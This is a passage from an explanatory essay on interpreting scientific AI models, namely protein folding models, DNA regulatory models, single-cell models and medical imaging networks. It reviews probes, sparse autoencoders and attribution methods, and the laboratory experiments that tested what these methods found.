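Lu and colleagues had to choose which properties to test. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary that revealed GraphCast's cyclone feature, can find properties that nobody thought of. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on five of ESMFold's trunk blocks and had a chatbot-style language model label 8,567 features based on where each was active. In the pair representation, 91% of the features described geometry, such as contact between distant parts of the chain, compared with 57% in the sequence representation.

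They also measured what the trunk adds to ESM-2 by training one set of probes on ESM-2's activations alone and another on those activations plus the trunk's features. The scores below are the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe had to tell | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features |
|---|---|---|
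| Whether two amino acids touch | 0.636 | 0.954 |
| Whether two paired strands run in the same direction | 0.873 | 0.959 |
| Whether an amino acid belongs to an enzyme's active site | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Whether an amino acid is buried inside the protein | 0.827 | 0.827 |

The trunk adds a lot of information about how amino acids relate to one another and almost none about individual ones. This fits the finding that the protein's shape forms in the pair representation.

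Liu and colleagues then used attribution to trace which features contribute to which later ones, and report that known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links. The standard was lenient. For example, they accepted a link from exposed acidic amino acids to long-range contacts because exposed amino acids tend to pair. They rejected a link from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form. A rejected link might be an error in ESMFold, a wrong label or unknown biology, and the percentage doesn't show how many are of each kind. When the researchers removed a feature while the model was running, the feature it was linked to changed 1.42 times as much as in a matched control, a real but modest effect.

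Researchers had earlier made dictionaries of features for protein language models. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) rewrote the 320 activations at each layer of a small version of ESM-2 as 10,240 features and compared them with the labels in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a labelled concept, such as a binding site, while at most 46 single activations did. In a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled parameters, hundreds of features matched particular kinds of amino acid, but none matched a biological concept. The biological features must therefore come from training, unlike the daily rhythms that appeared even in an untrained GraphCast.

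Simon and Zou tested a few features by intervention. Collagen, the protein in tendons, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and some features respond to this pattern. When the researchers strengthened these features at one glycine, ESM-2 gave a higher probability of glycine at a hidden position three places further on. When they did the same with features that respond to glycine in general, only the prediction at the altered position changed.

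### The case for a learned energy function

Roney and Ovchinnikov argue that AlphaFold2 has learned a general rule about which shapes suit which sequences, rather than storing many known shapes and matching new sequences to them. They describe this rule as an approximate energy function, meaning any score that is best near the true shape, not literally the free energy of physics. In their account, AlphaFold2 uses the evolutionary clue to find roughly where to look, and the later stages of the program search from there for a shape with a better score.

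They tested this by taking the clue away. They gave AlphaFold2 a sequence without any relatives, together with a candidate shape, or decoy, from which they had removed the sequence and most of the side chains. They then calculated

score = confidence in each part × confidence in the whole × similarity of output to decoy

where both confidence figures come from AlphaFold2. If the program can judge how well a shape suits a sequence, the more accurate decoys should score higher.

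They did this for 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The rank correlation between score and accuracy averaged 0.925, where 1 is perfect ordering. DeepAccNet, a network designed for this task, reached 0.831, and Rosetta's energy formula reached 0.760. But without relatives or a decoy, AlphaFold2's predictions averaged only 0.408 on the TM-score, which measures the similarity of two shapes from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is wrong.

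AlphaFold2 could thus pick out accurate structures that it could not produce. This is hard to explain if it looks up a stored shape for each sequence, which should have let it produce the shape without help. It also ranked decoys from CASP14 better than every method entered in that part of the contest.

But good ranking doesn't require physics either, because a program could learn from examples what a well-packed protein looks like and which amino acids belong in its core. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold's scores correlated with measurements of how strongly various proteins bind to one called LC8. The paper concludes that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but one that probably resembles the natural one only near stable shapes.

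### Signs of memorization

Some proteins switch between two quite different stable shapes without a change in sequence. A program with a good energy function should find both. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested this on 92 such proteins whose shapes were probably in the training data. More than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold2 and from AlphaFold 3 found both shapes for only 32 of them. For seven other proteins, whose second shape was not in the training data, a similar number of predictions succeeded for one.

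The drop from 35% to one in seven is weak evidence on its own, because a method with a true success rate of 35% would get at most one of seven right in about a quarter of such tests. The confidence scores are stronger evidence against the energy hypothesis. In one large set of predictions, 30% matched neither of the known shapes, but among the most confident predictions the figure was nearly 70%. AlphaFold2 also favoured the lower-energy shape only half of the time, which is no better than chance.

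The related sequences often contained evolutionary signs of both shapes, too. Two members of the same team had already found such signs for 56 of the 92 proteins, but AlphaFold2 failed to find both shapes for 35 of these.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested programs that predict a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug that binds to it. They took CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP, and changed every amino acid in the binding site in one of three ways:

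- They replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed the positive charges that hold the negatively charged ATP in place.
- They replaced them all with phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the site and push ATP out.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of a very different kind.

With glycine substituted into the binding site of the enzyme CDK2, all four programs, including AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1, still put ATP in the same place. With phenylalanine substituted instead, two of them left ATP entirely inside the site, and some predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 was in the training data, but the result was similar for MEK1, an enzyme that was not.

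In a larger test on 285 complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept the ligand in place in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly. It still responded somewhat to the alterations. When its confidence was above 80, it placed the ligand correctly in 78% of the unaltered complexes and 42–52% of the altered ones. In another experiment, Masters and colleagues changed a sugar step by step so that it could no longer form its usual bonds with a protein. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its pocket, while Boltz-1 left it close to the original site.

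Altering the rest of the protein has a similarly small effect. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) reports tests on 200 proteins with deliberately disruptive mutations. With 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. At 20%, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a good prediction. ESMFold's predictions changed much more between 20% and 40%.

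Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on memorized structures. But its predictions changed just as little when they altered proteins that had no close relative in the training data, which complicates that explanation. The predictions may change so little partly because AlphaFold 3 looks up evolutionarily related sequences. When 60% of a sequence is unchanged, the search will probably still find the original protein's relatives, whose sequences indicate the original structure. ESMFold doesn't look up relatives, which would explain why its predictions change more.

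The tests with altered sites and sequences also take the programs far from their training data, which consist largely of proteins that folded and ligands that bound. The programs have therefore had little chance to learn when a chain fails to fold or a molecule fails to bind. Their mistakes are good evidence that they don't calculate the forces between atoms, but not proof that they recall every prediction from training data. A program that had learned which shapes suit the sequences evolution produces would rank ordinary decoys well and still fail on a binding site full of phenylalanine. Similarly, learned weather models are accurate in familiar conditions but underestimate record-breaking heat.

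### How much is explained, and what is new

Researchers can now say where ESMFold and OpenFold turn chemistry into geometry, and they can predict which way a structure will change when they alter a charge or a distance inside the program. But they cannot use this account to predict the shape the program will give for a new sequence. If explaining a program means being able to predict both its outputs and the effects of interventions, the folding programs are only partly explained, and most of the calculation is still unexplained.

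The predicted structures are themselves new knowledge. In 2026 the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2 and has used it to predict more than a billion structures, according to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*. It is harder to say whether anyone has learned something new about proteins by looking inside the models.

The clearest successes are in finding missing labels. One of Simon and Zou's features responds to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins in which it was highly active had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. InterPro, another database, already listed the pattern for the remaining protein, so the finding was correct but not new. Simon and Zou also proposed binding sites in some bacterial enzymes, but these sites still need checking.

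*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) did this on a larger scale. It found at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a catalogue of protein shapes, and matched at least 8,077 little-known proteins from environmental samples to ones biologists had already characterized. These additions are useful, but they put proteins into existing categories. Posner and colleagues likewise describe the features found in protein language models as well-established concepts.

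*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to a discovery. It describes a model that predicts how much heat a nanobody, a small kind of antibody, can withstand. Some features associated with heat resistance matched known causes, such as disulfide bonds. Others involved amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. These amino acids remain candidate causes until someone changes them in real nanobodies and measures the effect.

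Onkar Gujral, who has made similar dictionaries, told MIT News in 2025 that when the models become much more powerful, "you could learn more biology than you already know". The models have grown since then. The language model behind ESMFold2 has 6 billion parameters, compared with 8 million in the one that Simon and Zou studied. Biohub has published a dictionary of about 16,000 features for the larger model. An AI system described the features by matching them to known biology in databases. The descriptions make the dictionary easier to use, but the method helps least with features that match nothing biologists have described.

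Lu and colleagues suggest a more direct way to learn about real proteins. Haemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the influenza virus, changes shape when its surroundings become more acidic, and certain histidines affect how acidic the surroundings must be to trigger the change. Researchers could steer the model's activations for such amino acids and see how the predicted shape responds. They could then compare this with measured shapes and the effects of real mutations, but nobody has yet reported the results of such a test.

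## Gene regulation: reading DNA models and testing the result in the laboratory

Researchers who study gene regulation have already done something close to what Lu and colleagues propose for proteins. They have tested explanations from learned models by editing the DNA of living cells and measuring the effects.

DNA is a long text in four letters, A, C, G and T. Almost all the cells in a body contain the same text, but a liver cell and a nerve cell use different genes. Proteins called transcription factors control much of this difference by attaching to short patterns of letters, called motifs, and turning nearby genes up or down. DNA also winds around protein spools, and most transcription factors have trouble reaching a motif on a spool. A spool and the roughly 150 letters of DNA wound around it are called a nucleosome.

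Biologists know these parts well, but they can't tell from a stretch of DNA which genes it will activate in which cells. This also limits what doctors can learn from a patient's genome, because more than 98% of the genetic variation observed in people lies outside the stretches that code for proteins.

### DNA models in 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA as input and predicts 5,930 sets of laboratory measurements for human cells, such as where the DNA is unpacked and how active each gene is. To predict the effect of a mutation, a user runs the model on the DNA with and without the change and compares the results. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, report that it matched or beat the best available models in 25 of 26 tests of this kind. Given one mutation that raises a gene's activity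 and one that lowers it, AlphaGenome ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier model. It is weaker on DNA that controls a gene from more than 100,000 letters away, and on differences between tissues.

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, without any laboratory measurements. It scores a mutation by how much less probable the altered sequence is than the original. *Beyond the Black Box* tested a 7-billion-parameter version on mutations in ACVRL1, a gene involved in a hereditary disorder of the blood vessels. Evo 2 ranked a harmful mutation above a harmless one about 80% of the time. With only 13 harmless mutations in the test, the true figure could be anywhere from 66% to 92%. On 39 mutations that several programs could score, it reached 71%, while AlphaMissense,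 which specialises in mutations that alter proteins, reached 94%.

### Scoring each letter

Biologists mostly explain such models by attribution, which scores each DNA letter by its influence on the prediction. Mathematicians have used similar scores to interpret a network trained on knots, and doctors see them as coloured overlays on medical scans.

The simplest method is in-silico mutagenesis, in which a researcher changes one letter of the input sequence, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* defines a letter's score as the largest change caused by any of its three possible replacements.

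In an invented example, a model predicts a binding strength of 10 if a sequence's second letter is G and its third is C, and 0 otherwise. In the sequence TGCA, changing the T or the A makes no difference, so each scores 0. Changing either the G or the C reduces the output from 10 to 0, so each scores 10. The scores add up to 20, although the predicted binding strength was only 10.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. The researcher starts from a reference sequence without the G or the C, where the output is 0, and puts the letters in one at a time. In either order, the first letter adds nothing and the second adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives each letter 5, so their contributions sum to the output of 10.

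An exact calculation is hopeless for real sequences, since 1,000 letters have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Faster methods use the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes as an input changes. Let x be 1 if the G is present and 0 if it is absent, let y do the same for the C, and allow values in between. The invented model is then

output = 10xy

The gradient for x is 10y, which is 10 at the real sequence and 0 at the reference. Integrated gradients, another method, averages the gradient along the straight path between them, which gives 5, the same as the Shapley value. A single backward pass through a network gives the gradients for all its inputs, whereas testing every single-letter change to a 1,000-letter sequence takes 3,000 runs. DeepSHAP, a popular program in genomics, approximates Shapley values with similarly little computation, and usually uses shuffled copies of the sequence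 as references.

This loses information. The table compares the invented model with two others that also give 10 for TGCA and 0 when both letters are missing.

| | G and C work only together | Each adds 5 | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with only one of them | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Loss from mutating G | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Loss from mutating C | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Loss from mutating both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
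| Shapley values of G and C | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

The Shapley values alone do not show what mutating the G would do. Single mutations distinguish the three models, but in the last column both letters score 0 even though the whole output depends on them. Only mutating both at once reveals this. A sequence of 1,000 letters has about 4.5 million double mutants, so researchers must use shortcuts or choose which pairs to test.

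### A proof that scores can mislead

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this weakness is general. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The method is complete, which means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of reference cases.
- The method is linear. If a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's score depends only on its own contribution.
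- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case in question with different behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks qualify.

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether a model responds to small changes in an input. Whatever rule they apply to the score, the theorem says that

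chance of detecting a real response + chance of correctly reporting none ≤ 1

where each chance is for the least favourable model in the family. Tossing a coin also achieves 1, because each chance is then 0.5.

For example, suppose a model's only input is temperature, and its output is 5 at 20 degrees and increases with temperature around that point. Completeness requires the score for temperature to equal 5 minus the model's average output over the reference cases. If that average is 5, the score is 0, and if it is 9, the score is −4. Changing the model's output at distant temperatures can produce either average without affecting its output near 20 degrees, so we can't infer from the score how the model behaves there.

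The theorem means that a positive score doesn't prove that raising an input would raise the output, and that a score of zero doesn't prove that the input is irrelevant. It is a worst-case result, though, and scores could be more reliable for the networks that training produces in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of which contained DNA sequences. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on simple tables of data, but not on images.

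*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring inputs one at a time fails even on very simple functions when the inputs matter as a group, and proposes scoring groups instead. Biologists do something similar when they treat a motif, rather than a single DNA letter, as the unit of analysis.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and rerunning the model as many times as needed to answer the question. This can take a lot of computation. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to find out with over 90% reliability whether a model responds to any of ten pixels.

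DNA is an easier case. The proof covers inputs that vary continuously and would extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, but a position in DNA has only four. The table shows that Shapley values can still mislead there. But because each letter has only three alternatives, a researcher can try them all with in-silico mutagenesis. This accurately shows how the model's output changes with each single change to the sequence. Finding out whether a cell would respond the same way takes an experiment.

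### From scores to spacing rules

BPNet was the model that showed how to get from scores to an experiment. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues described it in *Base-resolution models of transcription-factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (2021). They trained it on mouse embryonic stem cells to predict, letter by letter, where four transcription factors bind: Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4. They then worked towards a rule in stages:

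1. They scored every letter in the regions where the proteins bind, using DeepLIFT, a fast method related to DeepSHAP.
2. A program called TF-MoDISco collected short stretches with high scores, grouped the similar ones and averaged each group into a motif.
3. They put pairs of motifs into artificial sequences at different distances and recorded the binding that BPNet predicted.
4. They used CRISPR, a tool for editing genomes, to change letters in the stem cells' own DNA, and measured binding again.

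The third stage produced two kinds of rule, one about the spacing of motifs and one about how the proteins help one another bind. Nanog preferentially binds motifs spaced at multiples of about 10.5 letters, the length of one turn of the DNA helix, which puts them on the same side of the molecule. Some of the proteins also help another bind but get little or no help in return. For example, Nanog's binding depends strongly on a motif for Oct4 and Sox2, but Nanog's own motifs contribute almost nothing to Oct4's binding.

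The experiment on edited cells confirmed that one motif can help another without being helped in return. This is stronger evidence than an intervention on a network's activations, because the results in cells could have contradicted the model. But changing a few DNA letters disables a motif without moving it, so the experiment did not directly test the spacing rule.

Other researchers have since applied these methods on a larger scale. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* tested 138 pairs of motifs in models of 189 human cell types, averaging each effect over 100 sequences and five versions of the model. *JASPAR 2026*, a new edition of a standard motif database, includes motifs for 240 human transcription factors that its compilers extracted from BPNet models and checked against evidence from test-tube experiments. Biologists can now look up motifs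 learned by opaque models without running the models themselves.

An attribution can also describe the model correctly but mislead us about the cell. Laboratories find unpacked DNA using enzymes that cut it wherever they can reach, but these enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others. *ChromBPNet* shows that attribution on a model not corrected for this bias highlights the letters the enzyme prefers along with real motifs. Those scores are faithful because the model does use these letters to predict where cuts will appear, but they reflect the enzyme's bias rather than the cell's biology. After the developers trained a separate network to predict the bias and removed its contribution, the spurious scores disappeared and the real motifs stood out.

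### Where a motif acts

Ordinary attribution gives a letter a single score for its effect on a whole region, so opposing effects within that region can cancel out. If a motif lowers the signal by 4 at its own position and raises it by 2 on each side, its total is 0 and it seems to have no effect.

Julia Zeitlinger's laboratory, which also worked on BPNet, dealt with this by keeping the effects separate. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution). It calculates a Shapley value for every pair of positions, measuring how much the letter at position i contributes to the prediction at position j. In the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee objects that this is just DeepSHAP without the final summation. The developers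 agree that the algorithm is "computationally trivial" and say that the novelty lies in the idea and its uses in biology.

In a model of fruit-fly embryos, PISA showed that repeats of the letters CA create a small dip in accessibility with a raised shoulder on each side. Standard scores had missed this effect at the site where the team noticed it. When the team mutated 712 of these repeats on the computer, the dips flattened but the total signal hardly changed.

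The distance over which a motif affects binding can also hint at the cause. The Oct4-Sox2 motif influences binding over about 150 letters, roughly the length of DNA in a nucleosome, while a Nanog motif acts only close by. This is consistent with what biologists already knew about Oct4 and Sox2, that they can open up packed DNA and Nanog cannot.

PISA also helped remove the bias of MNase, an enzyme that laboratories use to map nucleosomes. A DNA letter that shifts a nucleosome should affect both of its ends, but one that attracts the enzyme should affect only the nearer end. Subtracting one end's scores from the other's therefore leaves the enzyme's preferences, which the team then removed from a model of yeast.

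### Moving a nucleosome in yeast

McAnany and colleagues used this corrected model to try to change a real genome. Near the yeast gene PHO5, a nucleosome normally covers a motif for a protein called Pho4. They used a search program to look for up to three letter changes that would expose the motif without altering it. In the design they chose, two of the changes created a new motif for another protein, Abf1, about 20 letters away. The model predicted that this would push the nucleosome to the right.

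They made the three changes in living yeast with CRISPR, and the nucleosome moved to the right. One referee asked whether they had tried other designs, and the published paper reports two more, one of which worked. Two successes out of three are encouraging, but three designs are too few to estimate the model's reliability. Another referee noted that PISA had played little part in the design, so the experiment mainly tests the model. It also confirms an explanation that people can state in a sentence, that an Abf1 motif pushes nucleosomes aside, though biologists already knew that Abf1 affects them.

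The model's less familiar findings are harder to explain. It located 12,791 places where runs of the letter A help to position nucleosomes. Several runs together can form a barrier that blocks the influence of motifs on the other side. No known yeast transcription factor binds these runs, and McAnany and colleagues say nobody understands how the barriers work. More generally, they caution that PISA shows the rules a model has learned about sequences, but not the proteins that carry them out.

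AlphaGenome has also produced a mixture of known and unexplained results. In some patients with leukaemia, a mutation 7,500 DNA letters from the gene TAL1 makes the gene too active. Simulated mutations of the surrounding letters showed that AlphaGenome's prediction depended on a motif for the protein MYB, which the leukaemia mutation creates. Laboratory researchers had found the same cause in 2014. The prediction also depended on a second motif nearby, but only when the leukaemia mutation was present. Avsec and colleagues say that this motif's role is unknown. Editing it in cells would show whether it affects TAL1's activity as the model predicts.

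### A dictionary for Evo 2

Attribution explains one prediction at a time. Evo 2's developers also trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary researchers have made for weather and protein models. They matched its features to biological structures including the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, transcription factor binding sites, and prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome.

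*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, independently tested the prophage feature. In some genomes the feature was active only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations specifically to find prophages scored 0.680. The feature's score is good, given that nobody trained it to find anything in particular. But a biologist who assumed that the feature means "prophage" would sometimes be wrong, and only an intervention could show whether Evo 2 uses the feature.

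### Models of single cells

Geneformer and scGPT use data on gene activity instead of DNA. Their developers took lists of how active the genes were in each of tens of millions of individual cells, and trained the models to fill in missing parts of the lists. Many biologists hoped the models would learn which genes control which others.

Both models are transformers, in which each item gathers information from the others according to weights called attention. Posner and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that these weights reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which ones cause changes in others. A high weight on gene A when the model predicts gene B therefore does not necessarily mean that A controls B.

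They also cite a test of whether the models can predict what happens to a cell when an experimenter switches a gene off. A model that has learned how genes control one another should be able to do this. The single-cell models predicted the results no better than simpler baselines, which can be as crude as taking the average of the effects seen for other genes.

The difference between the two kinds of model probably comes mainly from their data. Suppose gene C turns on both A and B. Across millions of cells, A and B rise and fall together, so a model can predict B very accurately from A. If someone switches A off, the model predicts that B will fall, but in a real cell B stays the same because C is still active. The data would look much the same if A controlled B or B controlled A.

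With DNA, most of this ambiguity disappears. A protein doesn't create the motif it binds to, so if the two occur together, the binding almost certainly didn't cause the sequence. A model could still credit a motif with the effect of a neighbour it usually appears with. But common motifs appear many thousands of times in a genome, in different surroundings and at different distances from each other, which helps a model separate their effects.

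The explanations of DNA models are also easier to check than accounts of which gene controls which. An attribution score highlights particular letters, and an experimenter can change those letters in a cell and measure binding at the same spot. Accounts of gene control are hard to confirm even when they are correct, because switching off one gene can affect hundreds of others, directly or through long chains of events.

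Single-cell models may still be able to learn causes. Experiments that switch genes off one at a time distinguish gene A controlling gene B from gene C controlling both, and models trained on enough data from these experiments may do better.

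## Medical scans and antibiotics: predictions experts could not make

Biologists who examined DNA models already knew about motifs and nucleosomes, so they had some idea what to look for. Doctors have known less about what to look for. Some learned models make accurate predictions from medical images in which specialists had never noticed anything relevant, and others have identified antibiotics that look quite unlike the known ones.

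### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows blood vessels spreading out from the optic disc, a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A darker patch to one side contains the fovea, which provides the sharpest vision. Doctors use these photographs to look for damage from diabetes and other diseases, but they did not expect to be able to tell from them whether a patient was a man or a woman.

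A neural network can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, as Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues found in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017). They trained it on photographs from 284,335 patients in two collections, UK Biobank (a British health study) and EyePACS (an American eye-screening service), and tested it on photographs from 13,025 others. Its AUC for sex was 0.97 in both collections. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing gives 0.5.

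The network's AUC of 0.97 means that it gets about 91% of people right, if the scores of men and women follow bell curves of equal width. Some later papers, including *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), describe the result as 97% accuracy, but an AUC is not a percentage of correct answers.

The network also estimated age in the UK Biobank group with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone. But it did not outperform SCORE, a standard risk calculator, at predicting heart attacks and similar events within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, and combining the two still gave 0.72. Only 105 patients had such an event, so the test could have missed a small benefit from combining them.

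Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) reported in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result for sex by mid-2020. A year later Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came close, using software that builds a network without programming. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives their AUC as 0.93. A network by Munk and colleagues reached only 0.80. The share of people Korot's network classified correctly fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source. The signal is therefore real, but networks seem to use it less well on unfamiliar photographs.

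Some researchers have looked for the signal by asking which parts of the photograph mattered to a network. Poplin's team found mainly the optic disc and the vessels, Korot's the fovea, and Munk's the disc. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) reports the disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. Together, these studies point to nearly every structure a doctor would name in the picture.

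The 2023 study also used feature visualization, which adjusts an image until a network gives it a higher score for one category. The adjustments that made a retina more "male" added thick vessels resembling the main arteries and veins. This suggests that men have thicker or more prominent vessels, which a doctor could check by measuring them. But the method shows what raises the network's score, which could be an exaggeration of a real difference or a pattern that no real retina has.

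Other researchers measured features that eye doctors already had names for, such as the angles of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it, and combined them in a simple formula to predict sex. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that the formula had an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's retinas had more green and blue and a more oval disc, and one of the arteries ran closer to the fovea.

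An AUC of 0.78 corresponds to about 71% correct answers, on the same assumption as before. Since guessing gives 50% and Poplin's network about 91%, using the named measurements gives roughly half of the network's advantage over guessing. The comparison is rough because the people and cameras were different, and it doesn't show that the network uses those measurements. To test that, someone could fit the formula to the network's own scores instead of to people's sex, then digitally change the shape or colour of the disc and see whether the scores change as the formula predicts.

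The 2026 paper still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive, even with heat maps and measurements. What causes men's and women's retinas to differ is also an open question. A list of the differences would not answer it, and the cause could be hormones, the size of the eye or something else.

### What a heat map leaves out

Most of the evidence about where the signal lies comes from heat maps, which are attribution scores overlaid on an image as colours. Poplin and colleagues showed three eye doctors 100 maps for each prediction, without telling them what the maps were meant to explain, and asked which structure or structures each map highlighted.

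| Prediction | Vessels | Optic disc | Nothing specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

It makes medical sense that vessels matter for blood pressure, and Poplin and colleagues call this encouraging. The result for sex is much harder to interpret, because a heat map shows which part of the picture a prediction depends on but not which property of that part. Suppose one network uses how oval the disc is, another uses its colour, and a third uses the angle at which an artery leaves it. All three could produce the same bright patch over the disc, so a doctor could not tell from the maps which network was which. Stretching the disc digitally, without changing its colour or the artery's angle, would change only the output of the network that uses shape.

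The network with the AUC of 0.97 has 22 million parameters, and the team averaged ten copies of it. To make the maps, they trained separate, smaller and less accurate networks that calculate a weight for each area of the photograph. The maps may accurately show what the small networks relied on, but the large one could have found additional signals elsewhere.

### Race from X-rays

A heat map is even less useful if the signal is everywhere in the picture. Judy Gichoya and colleagues encountered this in *Reading Race* (2021), where they trained ordinary networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks did this well on several kinds of scan, although clinical experts cannot do it from the same images. In the version published in a medical journal in 2022, the networks' AUCs on X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99.

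The team tested the obvious explanations by checking how well each could predict race by itself. Body mass index predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and the diseases visible in the scans with an AUC of 0.61, so neither explained much. The team then cropped the images, blurred them and added noise, and the networks still predicted race well. Even when the team filtered out everything but the finest detail, so that radiologists could no longer recognise the picture as an X-ray, the networks could still predict race.

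Later work traced part of the signal to how hospitals take and process X-rays. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, William Lotter (2024) studied two large public collections. Hospitals X-ray some patients standing at a fixed machine and others in bed with a portable one, which produces different images. Lotter found that such technical differences, including those in image processing, influenced the networks' predictions of race, and that they partly reflected imbalances between racial groups in the collections.

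Suppose a portable machine takes 60% of the images from one group and 40% of those from another. A network that recognised only the machine, and did so perfectly, would have an AUC of 0.60. Reaching 0.95 with this clue alone would require a split such as 95% and 5%. Hospitals' use of equipment does not differ nearly that much between groups, so either many small differences add up or the networks also use something in the body. Nobody has fully explained the signal.

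*Reading Race* points out that if a diagnostic network used race to misclassify all Black patients, radiologists could not discover this by looking at the same images. They would have to compare the network's error rates across groups. Networks were known to miss disease more often in some groups of patients, and Lotter reduced that gap by adjusting for the technical differences, without using any information about race. He fixed part of the fault without knowing all its causes, much as ECMWF's engineers did when they reduced the influence of soil moisture on their rain forecasts.

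### A possible marker of Alzheimer's disease in blood

In the work on retinas and X-rays, researchers have not managed to replace the network with a short list of measurements that does as well. A project on Alzheimer's disease came closer. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and the company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on such fragments and on other human DNA. The training data consisted of DNA letters and marks for methylation, a small chemical tag that cells attach to DNA and that helps control genes. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

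In 2026 Goodfire, a company that develops methods for interpreting neural networks, worked with Prima Mente to find out what the classifier relies on. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the steps:

1. They trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes could read a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were worse at telling which part of the genome it came from.
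2. They rewrote the activations with a sparse autoencoder and used attribution to find the features that mattered for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
3. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates they kept the 11 that most consistently helped to separate patients from healthy people.
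4. They combined the 11 in a simple formula and tested it on 25 people from a different study.

The result surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not fragment length. But length is a plausible signal. DNA wound around a nucleosome is partly protected from the enzymes that cut it, so many fragments in the blood are about 167 letters long, enough for one nucleosome and a short connecting piece. An excess of shorter fragments could mean that something has disturbed how cells package their DNA.

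The team also built formulas from other signals that researchers had proposed and tested them on the same 25 people. The last column gives the range in which the true AUC probably lies.

| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

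The test included so few people that the ranges overlap heavily. Fragment length did better than guessing, but the test can't show that it is a better marker than methylation. The final classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's disease dataset, so it does not simply detect any brain disease.

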